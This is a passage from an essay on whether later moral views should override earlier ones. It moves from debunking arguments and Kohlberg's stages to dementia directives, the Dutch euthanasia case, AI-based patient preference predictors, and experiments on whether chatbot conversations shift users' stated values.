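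You can't reasonably reply that pets do help patients, that you believe they do, and that you must therefore have seen the video that wasn't misleading. That reply assumes the belief in question is true. The experimenter also believes that pets help, but she doesn't have the same reason to worry. Somebody could have influenced her too, but she has no particular reason to think anyone did, whereas you have a 50 per cent chance of having seen the misleading video.

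Vavova proposes that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good independent reason to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the belief or the arguments for it. She doesn't require people to prove that they are reliable before they trust a belief. White had warned that this requirement would lead to general scepticism, because nobody can prove their own reliability while setting aside everything they believe.

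On this principle Cohen probably should become less confident. He considered Oxford and Harvard equally good places to learn philosophy, and his years at Oxford didn't change his mind about that. If there is a fact about the distinction, something is leading one group of students to the wrong answer, and that group could be his. He could keep his confidence if he had separate evidence that Harvard's professors were much more charismatic than Oxford's and that their students followed them uncritically.

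The vegetarian can ask the same question about how she gave up meat. Suppose she did so after moving in with vegetarians. She can't dismiss the worry by saying that eating meat is wrong and she was lucky to have those housemates. But perhaps they also showed her how slaughterhouses work, which gave her a reason to change her mind and didn't just influence her. And if people tend to adopt the morals of those they live with, that also casts doubt on what she believed when she lived with her meat-eating family. This evidence should make her less sure of both views rather than return her to the old one.

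Her doubts leave most of her moral beliefs in place. She can set aside her view about meat and still rely on what she thinks about cruelty to dogs or to people. Someone whose entire moral outlook changed at once would have no moral beliefs left to judge the change by. Vavova intends her principle only for local errors, so it gives no guidance in such a case.

### Beliefs one expects to hold later

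In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for beliefs that a person expects to have in the future, which he called Reflection:

P(A, given that my later probability for A will be r) = r

Suppose a woman thinks tomorrow's weather forecast is equally likely to leave her 90 per cent sure of rain or 30 per cent sure. Under Reflection, she should now be 60 per cent sure, the average of the two. If she knew the forecast would leave her 90 per cent sure, she should already be 90 per cent sure. Parfit relied on much the same idea when he said that someone who can predict a wiser change of mind has in effect already made that change.

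According to *Reflections on Reflection* (1994), van Fraassen defended this rule with a Dutch book argument, which is meant to show that anyone who breaks the rule can be led into bets that lose money whatever happens. Suppose I'm now 30 per cent sure of something and know that tonight I'll be 90 per cent sure. I would now accept 30p for a ticket that pays £1 if it is true, and tonight I would pay 90p to buy the ticket back. I would lose 60p whether or not it was true.

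But sometimes I should expect my later belief to be worse. A driver may know that after six drinks she will be 90 per cent sure she can drive home safely. If she is 30 per cent sure now, Reflection would require her to become 90 per cent sure before she has had a drink. The betting argument gives her a good reason to leave her wallet and car keys with a friend, but no reason to become more confident now. Van Fraassen (1995) notes that critics' examples mainly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would disturb his judgement. Bias causes the same difficulty. Someone about to join a tobacco company may expect to become more relaxed about selling cigarettes, but this gives her no reason to relax now.

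In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn (2023) describes the original principle as concerned with learning and other favourable changes of belief. If we restrict it to such changes, the drunk driver is no longer a counterexample. But then the vegetarian can't use the principle to find out whether her change of mind at 50 will count as learning, because she has to know that before applying it.

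To defer to her later moral belief, a person would need reason to think that her older self will know everything relevant that she knows now, and more, and will judge it at least as well. Her older and younger selves must also be answering the same question. If at 50 she uses "wrong" to mean only "against the law", she hasn't discovered that her younger self was mistaken. Finally, moral beliefs must be able to be correct or incorrect. If they are only tastes, a later one can rest on better information or fit better with her other attitudes, but it can't be more accurate.

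She will usually be unsure whether these conditions hold. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that killing animals for food is wrong, and then becomes convinced that at 50 she will be only 20 per cent sure. She thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that good arguments will have changed her mind, in which case she would trust the later figure. Otherwise convenience will have changed it, which she takes to be no evidence either way. She should still think that killing animals for food is probably wrong, but now be only 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 90 = 69 per cent sure.

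### Whether moral development has a direction

She could trust her later view more if moral thinking generally improved with age. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg believed that it develops through a fixed series of stages. He told people stories, such as one about Heinz, whose wife is dying and who can't afford the only drug that might save her. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should steal the drug, and he scored people's reasons, not their verdicts. The table gives a reason for stealing the drug at each stage, though people can also argue against stealing it at every stage.

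| Stage | What makes an act right | A reason for stealing the drug |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Obeying authority and avoiding punishment | Heinz will get into trouble if he lets her die |
| 2 | Serving one's interests and making fair exchanges | She would do the same for him |
| 3 | Being good in the eyes of people close to one | A loving husband would do it |
| 4 | Upholding laws and social duties | He took on a duty to protect her when he married her |
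| 5 | Respecting basic rights and fair agreements | Her right to life outweighs the owner's right to property |
| 6 | Following universal principles of justice | Anyone would agree to it if they didn't know which person in the story they would be |

Anne Colby, Kohlberg and two colleagues reported the main test of this theory in *A Longitudinal Study of Moral Judgment* (1983). They interviewed 58 American boys, aged 10, 13 or 16 at the start, every three or four years for twenty years. None of them skipped a stage, and they dropped back between one interview and the next in only about 4 per cent of cases, which measurement error could explain. Most of the men ended at stage 4 or slightly below it, and few reached stage 5. The researchers dropped stage 6 from their scoring manual because they had found too few examples of it.

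The low rate of regression depends partly on the scoring. Using an earlier system, Kohlberg and Richard Kramer reported in 1969 that about a fifth of the middle-class students in the study dropped back between late high school and the middle of college, often into a relativism that looked like stage 2, but had recovered by 25. Kohlberg later decided that these students were questioning conventional morality rather than returning to childish reasoning, and he and his colleagues revised the system. He may have been right about the students, but a low rate of regression is weaker evidence for a fixed sequence when researchers have revised the measure after people departed from that sequence.

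Carol Gilligan, who had worked with Kohlberg, objected in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that he had built his stages from interviews with boys and men. She thought women more often approach moral problems by asking who needs care and who is responsible for whom. Such answers tend to count as stage 3 in Kohlberg's system, below answers about laws and rights, so he might have mistaken a different way of thinking for a less developed one.

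Later evidence supports only part of this objection. Lawrence Walker's 1984 review, *Sex Differences in the Development of Moral Reasoning*, covered 108 samples, and males scored significantly higher than females in only eight of them. In *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation* (2000), Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde combined 113 studies. Women used care reasoning more than men by about 0.28 standard deviations, and men used justice reasoning more than women by about 0.19. Both differences are small, and most people use both kinds of reasoning. But Gilligan's doubt that rights should rank above care doesn't depend on how men and women differ.

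In *Cross-Cultural Universality of Social-Moral Development* (1985), John Snarey reviewed 45 studies from 27 countries and found Kohlberg's earlier stages almost everywhere. Stage 5 was rare, and it was missing from the traditional village societies in the review. Kohlberg may have described how children everywhere learn to consider more people's points of view, and then added a final stage that suits educated people in cities.

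Even a universal sequence of stages wouldn't prove that people's moral views improve, since predictable changes can be for the worse, as when eyesight declines with age. Kohlberg argued separately that higher stages are better because they can settle conflicts in ways that everyone involved could accept. That is a moral claim, which interview results can't establish. His stages also describe how people reason rather than what they conclude, so two people at stage 4 can disagree about eating meat. At best, the vegetarian could expect to reason about the question in a more developed way at 50, but she couldn't infer that her answer would be better.

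### Changes of answer within two weeks

Colby and her colleagues waited years between interviews. People have less time to develop over a few days, so reversals in that time give some idea of how noisy moral judgements are. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive the only available kidney. The researchers described the patients by eight features, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, drinking before diagnosis and the years of life a transplant would add.

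Participants could take part in up to five sessions of 60 choices each over about two weeks. The analysis included only the 404 of 1,410 participants who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. Six of the cases appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the features and switched the patients' positions so that people would be less likely to remember the cases.

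For each repeated case, Keswani and colleagues measured how often participants departed from their own most common answer. The average rate ranged from about 6 to 20 per cent across cases, and was lowest when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. Each case appeared six times over three sessions, and someone who tossed a coin each time would depart from their most common answer about 34 per cent of the time. In the hardest cases, participants therefore did so more than half as often as they would have by tossing a coin. These figures also include reversals within a single session, when people had little time to rethink their principles.

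Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, to estimate how much each feature counted. The models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart, with a correlation of −0.12. The researchers then split people at the median on two measures, the consistency of their answers and the agreement between their models:

| Answers to repeated cases | Models of the person's choices | People | Pattern over the sessions |
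|---|---|---|---|
| More consistent | More stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and on fewer as time went on |
| More consistent | Less stable | 49 | Began with more features, then also relied on fewer |
| Less consistent | More stable | 55 | Kept using many features, with little change |
| Less consistent | Less stable | 153 | Kept using many features, but changed how much each counted |

Noise may account for many of the changes in the last group, which look like large changes of principle. A model based on 60 inconsistent choices will vary from session to session even if the person's principles stay the same. The measure of how far the models shifted also adds up the differences between consecutive sessions, so it can only rise. People in this group answered faster than the group above them in the table, which may mean they thought less about each case.

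Inconsistency also made people harder to predict. The researchers trained models on part of each person's answers and tested them on the rest. Depending on the type of model, the error rate was about 5 to 16 percentage points higher for the group that was unstable on both measures than for the group that was stable on both. The smaller gap came from a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, which did worse than the individual models in every group. For three of the four training sessions, predictions for the least stable group also got worse as the number of choices between the training data and the predicted answer grew. A more powerful model might do better, but for someone who answers the same case differently on different days, it would have to predict when her answer will change.

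Participants were less consistent on cases that their other choices suggested they found difficult. Keswani and colleagues take this as evidence that the reversals aren't just random noise, but noise would produce the same pattern. If a participant considers two patients almost equally deserving, a small lapse of attention can change her choice, whereas it would take a much larger lapse to reverse an easy one.

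The participants who came to use fewer features are the hardest to interpret. A man might at first weigh both the years of life a transplant would add and how much each patient used to drink, but by the fourth session consider only the years of life. He may have decided that nobody should be denied a kidney because of past drinking. Or he may be tired of reading eight features for each patient and have settled on the one he finds most important. Both explanations predict the same choices, so recording more of them wouldn't show which is right if he remained equally tired each time.

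Researchers could test for fatigue by giving him a shorter session after a long rest. If drinking mattered to him again, tiredness would be the better explanation. They could also ask for his reasons, as Keswani and colleagues recommend, and show him his earlier answers. His explanation would be useful but not conclusive, since people in the choice-blindness experiments sincerely defended answers they had never given. If he still ignored drinking after six months, it would be more likely that he had changed his mind, though we still wouldn't know whether the change was for the better.

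### What would show that a change was learning

In *Etiological Debunking Beyond Belief*, Schechter proposes that learning about the origins of a belief, desire or emotion can undermine it by giving us reason to think that nothing satisfactorily explains how the attitude comes to be fitting. So to find out whether a moral change was a case of learning, we can ask whether its cause also helps to make the new attitude fitting.

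Suppose one man gives up meat after visiting a slaughterhouse and seeing pigs panic. The pigs' fear explains why he changed his mind, and it is also a reason against killing them. Another man stops objecting to slaughterhouses after a meat company hires him. His salary would probably have had the same effect however much the pigs suffered, so his new view is poor evidence that his old one was wrong. Both men might feel, like Callard's aspirants, that they now see something they had missed, so that feeling doesn't distinguish the two cases.

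It would help to know whether the same experience leads people who began with different views to the same conclusion. If Cohen's twins disagreed about meat because they were raised differently, then came to agree after visiting the same slaughterhouse, their upbringing couldn't explain the agreement. A shared bias still could, for example if the guide had shown them only the cruellest part of the process.

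If the vegetarian discovered that mussels almost certainly feel no pain and started to eat them, she would clearly have learned something, but her values would be the same. It is harder to show that she has learned something when the value itself changes. Suppose that at 20 she objects only to animals' suffering, and by 50 she also thinks it wrong to kill them painlessly. No fact about pain could have led her to that second view. She might point out that even at 20 she would have been appalled if a neighbour had painlessly killed a healthy dog because he was going on holiday, and that her old principle couldn't explain why. Her younger self could have recognised that as a reason to change her mind, but she could also have kept the principle and decided that the neighbour had done nothing wrong.

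## Dementia and the conflict between earlier and later wishes

The vegetarian can compare her old view with her new one and ask why it changed. Someone with advanced dementia may be unable to do this, and then other people have to decide whether to follow her earlier or later wishes.

Philosophers usually discuss this problem using the case of Margo, a woman in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student described in 1991. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* quotes an account of her as "carefree, always cheerful", and she expressed no wish to die. Suppose that years earlier, when she was well, Margo had signed an advance directive refusing life-prolonging treatment if she developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. Her doctors must either let a contented woman die or override her directive.

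### Dworkin, Dresser and Jaworska on Margo

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the doctors should follow the directive. He held that people have experiential interests in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones, and critical interests in what makes a life genuinely better, such as raising a family well or doing work they can be proud of. Margo's enjoyment of her days serves only her experiential interests. If she had built her life around independence and learning, she might have thought that ending it with years of pleasant confusion would make it worse. Critical interests can also suffer without the person noticing. Most people would think it bad for a scientist if, while she lay in a coma, her life's work turned out to rest on a colleague's fraud.

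*Remaining True to Ourselves* (Franklin-Hall, 2024) explains why Dworkin looks to the past only in cases like Margo's. Dworkin thinks something can improve a person's life in the critical sense only if she endorses its value. Ordinarily we should go by what she endorses now, so a healthy Margo who changed her mind could cancel her directive. But once she has lost her sense of her life as a whole, she has no present view of what would make it good, so Dworkin turns to the views she used to hold. His argument about autonomy leads to the same conclusion. He thinks the right to run one's own life protects the ability to act from one's own character and convictions. Because Margo has lost that ability, he concludes that nothing she says now can cancel the directive.

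Dworkin therefore relies on an idea of true values close to Watson's. For him, Margo's considered judgement about how to live is her own in a way that her enjoyment of an afternoon is not.

Rebecca Dresser, a law professor, answered that doctors should consider the patient as she is now. Dresser holds that a patient's interests depend on present mental and physical capacities, and that it is "nonsense" to claim that dignity or privacy affects the well-being of many severely impaired patients. Margo can benefit from antibiotics, and her decline doesn't distress her.

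This is the view that present values decide, but the healthy woman's values were also present ones when she signed, so Dresser needs a reason to prefer the patient's. Her reason is that only the patient still has interests that treatment can affect. Dresser has also doubted whether people who write directives know enough about what lies ahead, which is closer to the view that later values can be better informed. Margo knows what living with dementia is like, which her healthy self did not. But she can no longer compare it with her old life, so the experience hasn't made her a better judge.

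One of Franklin-Hall's cases makes Dresser's position look less attractive. Mr. Amato, who has Alzheimer's, used to think privacy and propriety essential to a dignified life. He now wanders half-dressed around the shared areas of his care home, and the staff do nothing because he doesn't seem to mind. On Dresser's view nothing has gone wrong for him, yet his children are disturbed on his behalf. Dresser could reply that staff should treat all residents decently whether or not they notice, but that wouldn't explain why Mr. Amato's earlier values seem relevant.

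The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argued in 1999 that Dworkin had underestimated what patients can still do. On her account, a person who values something must be able to give some reason why it is good and recognise that she could be wrong. The person doesn't need a view of her whole life, and many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's can still value things in this way. Franklin-Hall's Ms. Bell, for example, always wanted certain heirlooms to stay in the family, but now gives them to neighbours and takes joy in doing so. If Ms. Bell still thinks it worthwhile to make other people happy, Jaworska would say that she has changed her values as anyone might, and that others should go by the new ones.

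Jaworska later argued that others should turn to a patient's earlier values only when she can no longer care about anything. Caring involves a lasting emotional attachment, but the patient doesn't have to justify it. Jaworska agrees with Dresser that present values decide, but uses something like the endorsement account to determine which patients still have values of their own. On this view, whether Margo should get the antibiotics depends on whether she cares about the people and activities around her or merely enjoys them at the time, which her doctors may find hard to judge.

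Franklin-Hall objects that, on Jaworska's later view, an interest can vanish and then return. Suppose that at 85 Ms. Bell still cares about some things but no longer cares about keeping the heirlooms in the family, so keeping them is no longer in her interest. If by 88 she can't care about anything, her old values apply again, and keeping the heirlooms is back in her interest. Her daughter could foresee this when Ms. Bell was 85 and start hiding the heirlooms.

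He proposes instead that an earlier value lapses only if the person can still understand what she used to value and why. In that case she has revised it, and others should respect the revision. If the disease has taken away that understanding, she never reconsidered the value, and it still counts alongside whatever she cares about now. Another of his characters, Ms. Henderson, had long given part of her income to her church and meant to continue for life. Because of dementia, she can no longer understand that commitment, but continuing the payments need not take away anything that matters to her today. Whether she still cares about other things, such as her cat, seems irrelevant to the case for continuing them.

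Franklin-Hall's proposal fits the view that what matters is how a change came about. It has an awkward consequence when the earlier value was bad. If a man used to refuse help from foreign nurses and has forgotten why he minded, his prejudice still counts under the proposal as his last considered judgement. Franklin-Hall agrees with Dworkin that critical interests are partly objective, so he could answer that acting on a worthless value benefits no one.

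Under this proposal, Margo's directive and her present pleasures might both count, and someone would have to weigh them against each other. Franklin-Hall deliberately avoids life-and-death cases. Pettigrew's weighted sum allows for this, but if the weights depend on shared memories, as he suggests they might, the weight given to the healthy Margo's wishes would shrink as the disease advanced.

### The Dutch euthanasia case

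Courts in the Netherlands decided a case in which a patient had asked in advance for a doctor to end her life. Euthanasia is a crime there unless a doctor follows the requirements of an Act that took effect in 2002. Among other things, the doctor must be satisfied that the patient's request is voluntary and well considered, and that she is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. If the patient can no longer express her will, the doctor may act on a written request she made while she was competent. The requirements then apply "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes), but the Act doesn't specify those changes.

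Buijsen (2022), in *Mutatis Mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*, describes how a 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease changed her request for euthanasia. She had seen her mother spend years in a nursing home with dementia. Soon after her diagnosis, she signed a directive asking for euthanasia once she could no longer live at home with her husband, but while she was "still somewhat competent". In January 2015 she changed the directive to ask for it "when I consider the time right". Over the following year she told her family doctor that she wanted euthanasia if she had to go into a nursing home. At home she often said that she wanted to die, "but not now", and she never asked the doctor to go ahead.

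By the time she entered a nursing home in The Hague, she could no longer decide about euthanasia. She missed her husband, though one doctor who saw her there found her cheerful. When the home's geriatrician asked whether she wanted to die, she answered several times that things hadn't got that bad yet. Her husband asked the geriatrician to act on the directive, and in 2016 the geriatrician did. With the family's knowledge, the geriatrician secretly put a sedative in the patient's coffee. The patient drew back when the drip went in, then woke and tried to sit up during the injection. Her family helped hold her down while the geriatrician quickly gave the rest of the dose.

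Five bodies ruled on what the doctor had done:

| Body | Decision | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Euthanasia Review Committee | The doctor had not met the legal requirements | The two versions of the directive conflicted, and she should have stopped when the patient resisted |
| Regional Disciplinary Board | Reprimand | The directive was ambiguous, and she had not tried to discuss her plan with the patient |
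| Central Disciplinary Board | Warning instead of a reprimand | She had examined the patient thoroughly and consulted other professionals |
| District Court of The Hague (2019) | Acquittal | The directive would be pointless if the patient had to confirm it after losing the ability to decide |
| Supreme Court (2020) | Upheld the acquittal and set aside the disciplinary decision | Doctors may interpret a written request in the light of the circumstances |

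Much of the disagreement came from the words "when I consider the time right". The patient may have meant to keep the decision for herself, in which case she never made it. The Supreme Court concluded that she had clearly chosen the move to a nursing home as the right time. Buijsen notes that nobody found out why she had changed the wording.

Under the general rules in the Dutch Supreme Court's *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia* (2020), the patient's written request must ask specifically for euthanasia if advanced dementia leaves her unable to express her will. She must also be suffering unbearably. Her behaviour or words may show that her condition isn't the one she had in mind when she made the request. Buijsen adds that, under the ruling, what she says after she can no longer form a will doesn't automatically withdraw her request.

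The Court therefore required both the earlier woman's request and the later woman's suffering, whereas on Dworkin's argument the request would have authority even if she were happy. A doctor couldn't lawfully end the life of someone as contented as Margo, whatever she had written. Her refusal of antibiotics is different, because it doesn't ask anyone to end her life. The Court treated the later woman's words mainly as evidence of her condition, so "not now" isn't a veto. Jaworska would ask whether the patient said it because of something she still cared about, such as seeing her husband.

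Buijsen criticises the Court for relying on parliamentary documents that were about twenty years old and never mentioning human rights. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a state that allows euthanasia must protect people who can't choose death freely and with full understanding. It must also respect the right of people who can make that choice to decide how and when they die. The first duty mainly protects the woman as she was in the nursing home, and the second mainly protects her as she was when she signed the directive. Buijsen thinks the Court may have reached the best interpretation of the law but failed to show that it was the best.

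Asscher and van de Vathorst (2020) explain in *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor* that the Court heard the case to clarify the law, so its ruling had no further consequences for the doctor. In November 2020 the review committees changed their guidance to match the ruling. Under the new guidance, doctors need not agree a time for euthanasia with a patient who can no longer understand what euthanasia means, and they may sedate the patient first if they expect agitation. Of 947 euthanasia cases involving dementia that doctors reported from 2012 to 2019, only 14 were based on a written directive.

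### How stable wishes about treatment are

A directive is a poor guide if people often change their minds about treatment. Earlier reviews found that they mostly don't, but those reviews relied on studies that asked people only twice, a short time apart. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 newer studies covering 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, more than half of the patients changed their goals or preferences at least once. These often changed along with the patients' health, mood or understanding of their illness. In one study, patients who misunderstood their prognosis were more likely to move towards wanting aggressive treatment.

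These figures probably overstate how often people really changed their minds. Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single change, and researchers asked the questions between two and seven times, depending on the study. Suppose someone's wishes never change, but she gives the opposite answer by mistake one time in ten. She has an 18 per cent chance of appearing unstable if researchers ask twice, and a 52 per cent chance if they ask seven times. In the better studies, the share of patients who changed rose by about 7 percentage points with each extra round of questions. Some of that rise may reflect real changes, since asking more often also catches changes that later reverse.

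People's wishes about living longer may be less stable than their other wishes. *The stability of care preferences following acute illness* followed frail older people for 24 weeks after a sudden illness. Among those with enough answers to compare, 86 per cent were consistent about the importance of being comfortable, but only 61 per cent about the importance of extending life, the subject of a directive like Margo's.

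*End-of-Life Care Preferences of Older Patients with Multimorbidity*, a systematic review of people with several long-term illnesses, found that most would accept treatments such as resuscitation or a ventilator in their present state, but fewer would accept them when they imagined being dependent on others or terminally ill. People may judge such states more harshly when imagining them than when living in them, but the imagined states were also worse than the patients' present health. The comparison therefore doesn't show that these patients would change their minds if they became dependent or terminally ill.

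None of the studies that Murali and colleagues reviewed was specifically about dementia. They recommend preparing patients and families to decide when the time comes, instead of relying on wishes recorded earlier. That advice suits a cancer patient who can still say what she wants, but with dementia the conversation has to happen while the patient can still take part. A wish she repeats over several years, in good moods and bad, is better evidence than a document signed once.

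### How well relatives and computers predict them

If a patient has left no directive, or one that doesn't cover her situation, her relatives usually try to choose as she would have chosen. A 2006 review by David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler found that relatives and other representatives correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences 68 per cent of the time. A coin toss would be right 50 per cent of the time on a yes-or-no question, and if 70 per cent of patients would refuse a treatment, always guessing refusal would be right 70 per cent of the time, without any knowledge of the individual patient.

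Wendler and Annette Rid proposed a patient preference predictor, which would use large surveys to estimate what people of a patient's age, sex and background usually want. Critics objected that the prediction would not be based on the patient's own reasons.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, responded with a version that would learn from the patient herself. Engineers would start with a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict which words come next, and train it further on material by or about one person. This could include:

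- her emails, blog posts and social media activity
- her medical records and recorded conversations with her doctors
- her answers to questionnaires about imaginary medical situations
- her browsing and shopping histories
- what relatives said about her wishes, especially if she had left little else

Engineers could give the medical material more weight by training the model on it more often. The model would estimate which treatment the patient would choose, how she would want others to make the decision and how sure she would be. Relatives and doctors could then consider these estimates along with other evidence. Earp and colleagues cite a finding that only 21.8 per cent of patients still gave priority to involving their families after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want.

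In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues report that they haven't yet completed and formally tested a prototype. In the closest medical test, *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Starke and colleagues used other machine-learning methods. They trained models on survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland and reached an average accuracy of up to 70.6 per cent. That is close to the figure for relatives, but the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different people and questions.

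A second result is closer to the proposed method but wasn't about medical treatment. Researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind interviewed 1,052 people for about two hours each, then had language models use the interviews to predict each person's answers to a social survey. The models matched people's answers about 85 per cent as well as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80 per cent of their answers, the models would have matched 68 per cent (0.85 × 80). Earp and colleagues suggest that 85 per cent accuracy on medical questions would be much better than most relatives achieve. But a model that matched 68 per cent of a patient's choices would do no better than the relatives in the 2006 review.

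### Old writings and former values

A model trained on decades of a patient's writing may reflect values the patient no longer holds. Earp and colleagues imagine one that cites a 1990 email to support its prediction. In the email, a man named John said he would never want to live like a friend's father, who couldn't communicate after a stroke. They call the email relevant but not decisive, because John might have written it at thirty and changed his mind after getting to know people who had survived strokes.

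The amount a person wrote at different ages could also distort the result. If a woman wrote 5,000 posts in her twenties and 200 of similar length in her sixties, about 96 per cent of this material would come from her twenties. Unless engineers corrected for this, her earlier values would have far more influence than her later ones. But they couldn't safely rely on her latest writing alone. If the tone of her emails changed in the two years before her diagnosis, she might have changed her mind, or the disease might already have begun to affect her.

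Earp and colleagues would let people exclude material that no longer represents them, such as social media posts more than ten years old. This helps people who know they have changed and think to say so, but not those whose values have changed without their noticing. They also point out that directives can be years out of date, that relatives rely on old memories too, and that a model could include material from the patient's last few months or weeks. These points are a fair reply to anyone who would reject the model for using old material but trust a daughter's memory of a conversation in 1990, but they don't show that the model would identify which of the patient's values were current.

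A more promising suggestion is to use the model while the patient is still competent. It could draft an advance directive for her, and she could correct anything that no longer matched her wishes. She would have to read it carefully, since people in the choice-blindness experiments accepted and defended answers opposite to their own.

Earp and colleagues also agree with a critic that the model shouldn't simply predict what a patient would choose. If she would refuse an injection only because needles terrify her, they want the model to identify the treatment that fits her deeper values. This brings the proposal close to the ideal adviser and makes the model harder to test. Researchers can check its predictions against what competent people say they would choose, but accurate predictions wouldn't show that the model could distinguish a person's deeper values from her fears.

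Even a model that passed every test would only estimate what a patient wanted before she lost the ability to decide. That estimate could help the family of an unconscious patient who had never discussed treatment, but Margo's family already know what she wanted because she signed a directive. Earp and colleagues say doctors should also ask patients what they want now, both for clues to their earlier wishes and because their present wishes may matter in their own right. If Margo said she wanted to get better, her doctors would still have to decide whether to give her the antibiotics.

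## Whether AI systems change what their users value

A model that predicts what a patient would have wanted is supposed to leave her values unchanged. But most people who talk to an AI system are still making up their minds, and the conversation may affect what they care about. Social media feeds may also affect what their users care about. Researchers have tested both in experiments with real users, though most measured something other than values.

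### Four effects that look alike

Suppose Ana talks to an AI assistant about adoption for half an hour, and afterwards rates adopting at 6 instead of 4. The new rating could mean any of four things:

| Effect | What happened to Ana | How a study could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answer | The conversation put happy families in her mind, and by dinner she is back at 4 | Assign people to the conversation at random, and ask the same question before and after |
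| Changed belief | She learned that she could keep her job, which she had thought impossible | Also ask people what they think the facts are, and see whether correcting a mistake reverses the answer |
| Changed value | She cares more about bringing up a child for its own sake | Look for matching shifts in choices the conversation never touched, which new facts can't explain |
| Lasting changed value | She still cares more about it a year later | Ask again after months, on a day without AI, and compare her with people who never had the conversation |

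Researchers can only collect answers, so every study starts with a changed answer. Any of the other three effects could explain the change, but each needs extra evidence. How long the change lasts isn't enough alone to tell them apart, because a changed belief can last as long as a changed value. For example, Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 that conversations with a chatbot durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories.

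### Ten minutes with a thinking partner

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Deflecting the Value Compass*. They asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing three real dilemmas from Reddit, each of which set personal interests against obligations to other people. In one, a man has been offered a better-paid job in another city, but his partner likes the city where they live. After writing each piece of advice, participants completed a different third of a questionnaire on Schwartz's values.

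The first and third dilemmas involved no AI. For the second, 150 participants discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing. The researchers told the models to act as a thinking partner and not to recommend a decision or argue for any value. The other 50 read a fixed text that set out the considerations already in the dilemma. The same three models had helped to produce this text.

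Rahman and colleagues scored each person's "personal focus" by taking the average for openness to change and self-enhancement, and subtracting the average for conservation and self-transcendence. All four groups began slightly on the social side. After the second dilemma, the people who had talked to a chatbot had moved further towards personal focus than the people who had only read:

| Model | Extra shift on the six-point scale | In standard deviations |
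|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The shift came mainly from self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power, not from openness to change. Participants' adjusted scores for self-transcendence fell, but their unadjusted ratings barely moved, so they probably didn't come to care less about other people. They rated success and influence higher, which lowered the adjusted scores for their other values.

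By the end of the third dilemma, which took about six minutes, the differences between the chatbot groups and the readers had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points. About a third of that narrowing happened because the readers' scores rose, so the chatbot groups had not quite returned to their starting scores. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.37 points or more, so it could have missed a small remaining effect.

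It is much more likely that the conversation behind the first shift made some considerations easier to bring to mind than that it changed what people valued. A real change in values would mean that ten minutes with a chatbot did as much as about twenty years of ageing did to the average Dutch adult's universalism, the fastest-moving value in that panel. Rahman and colleagues interpret the shift in roughly the same way, comparing it to a magnet that briefly deflects a compass. On the definitions used here, the shift counts as a change in people's answers to a question about values, not in the values themselves.

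The experiment also can't establish that the AI, rather than the extra thinking, caused the shift. Participants who chatted spent nearly four minutes longer on the second dilemma than those who read, and nobody discussed it with another person. A friend who asked good questions might have had the same effect. Rahman and colleagues suggest that all three models share a Western emphasis on personal achievement, which would explain why the shifts were so similar. Testing this would require varying the values the models express.

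Participants' opinions of the chatbot didn't predict how far they shifted, so a user who finds an assistant fair and helpful can't infer that it hasn't changed her priorities. The chatbot also affected the advice participants wrote, which shared more words and ideas with their own conversation than with someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. But participants' advice didn't become more alike overall.

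Effects can last longer when somebody intends them. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Teng and others in which five-minute chats with a chatbot told to shift people's moral judgements shifted them for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. A half-hour exercise without AI, designed by Sharon Arieli, Adam Grant and Lilach Sagiv to make people value helping others, still had a detectable effect four weeks later. The chatbot experiment measured verdicts on particular cases, but the exercise study measured a value, so a brief exercise can apparently change people's value ratings for longer than a passing mood would last.

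### Chatbots that argue for a policy

Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, tested chatbots that took sides. They asked 336 Americans how far the government should raise or cut defence spending, on a scale from 1 to 8. Participants then exchanged at least six messages with a chatbot and answered again. One chatbot argued for more spending, one argued for less, and one stayed neutral. The average changes were:

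| Chatbot | Change in support for defence spending |
|---|---|
| Argued for an increase | +0.18 |
| Neutral | −0.25 |
| Argued for a decrease | −0.44 |

Support was 0.43 points higher among people who talked to the chatbot that argued for an increase than among those who talked to the neutral one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The chatbot that argued for a decrease did not produce reliably different results from the neutral one. Wise and colleagues conclude that both persuasive chatbots were effective, partly because support fell significantly among people who talked to the one that argued for a decrease. But support also fell among people who talked to the neutral chatbot, so much of that fall may have come from just thinking about the budget.

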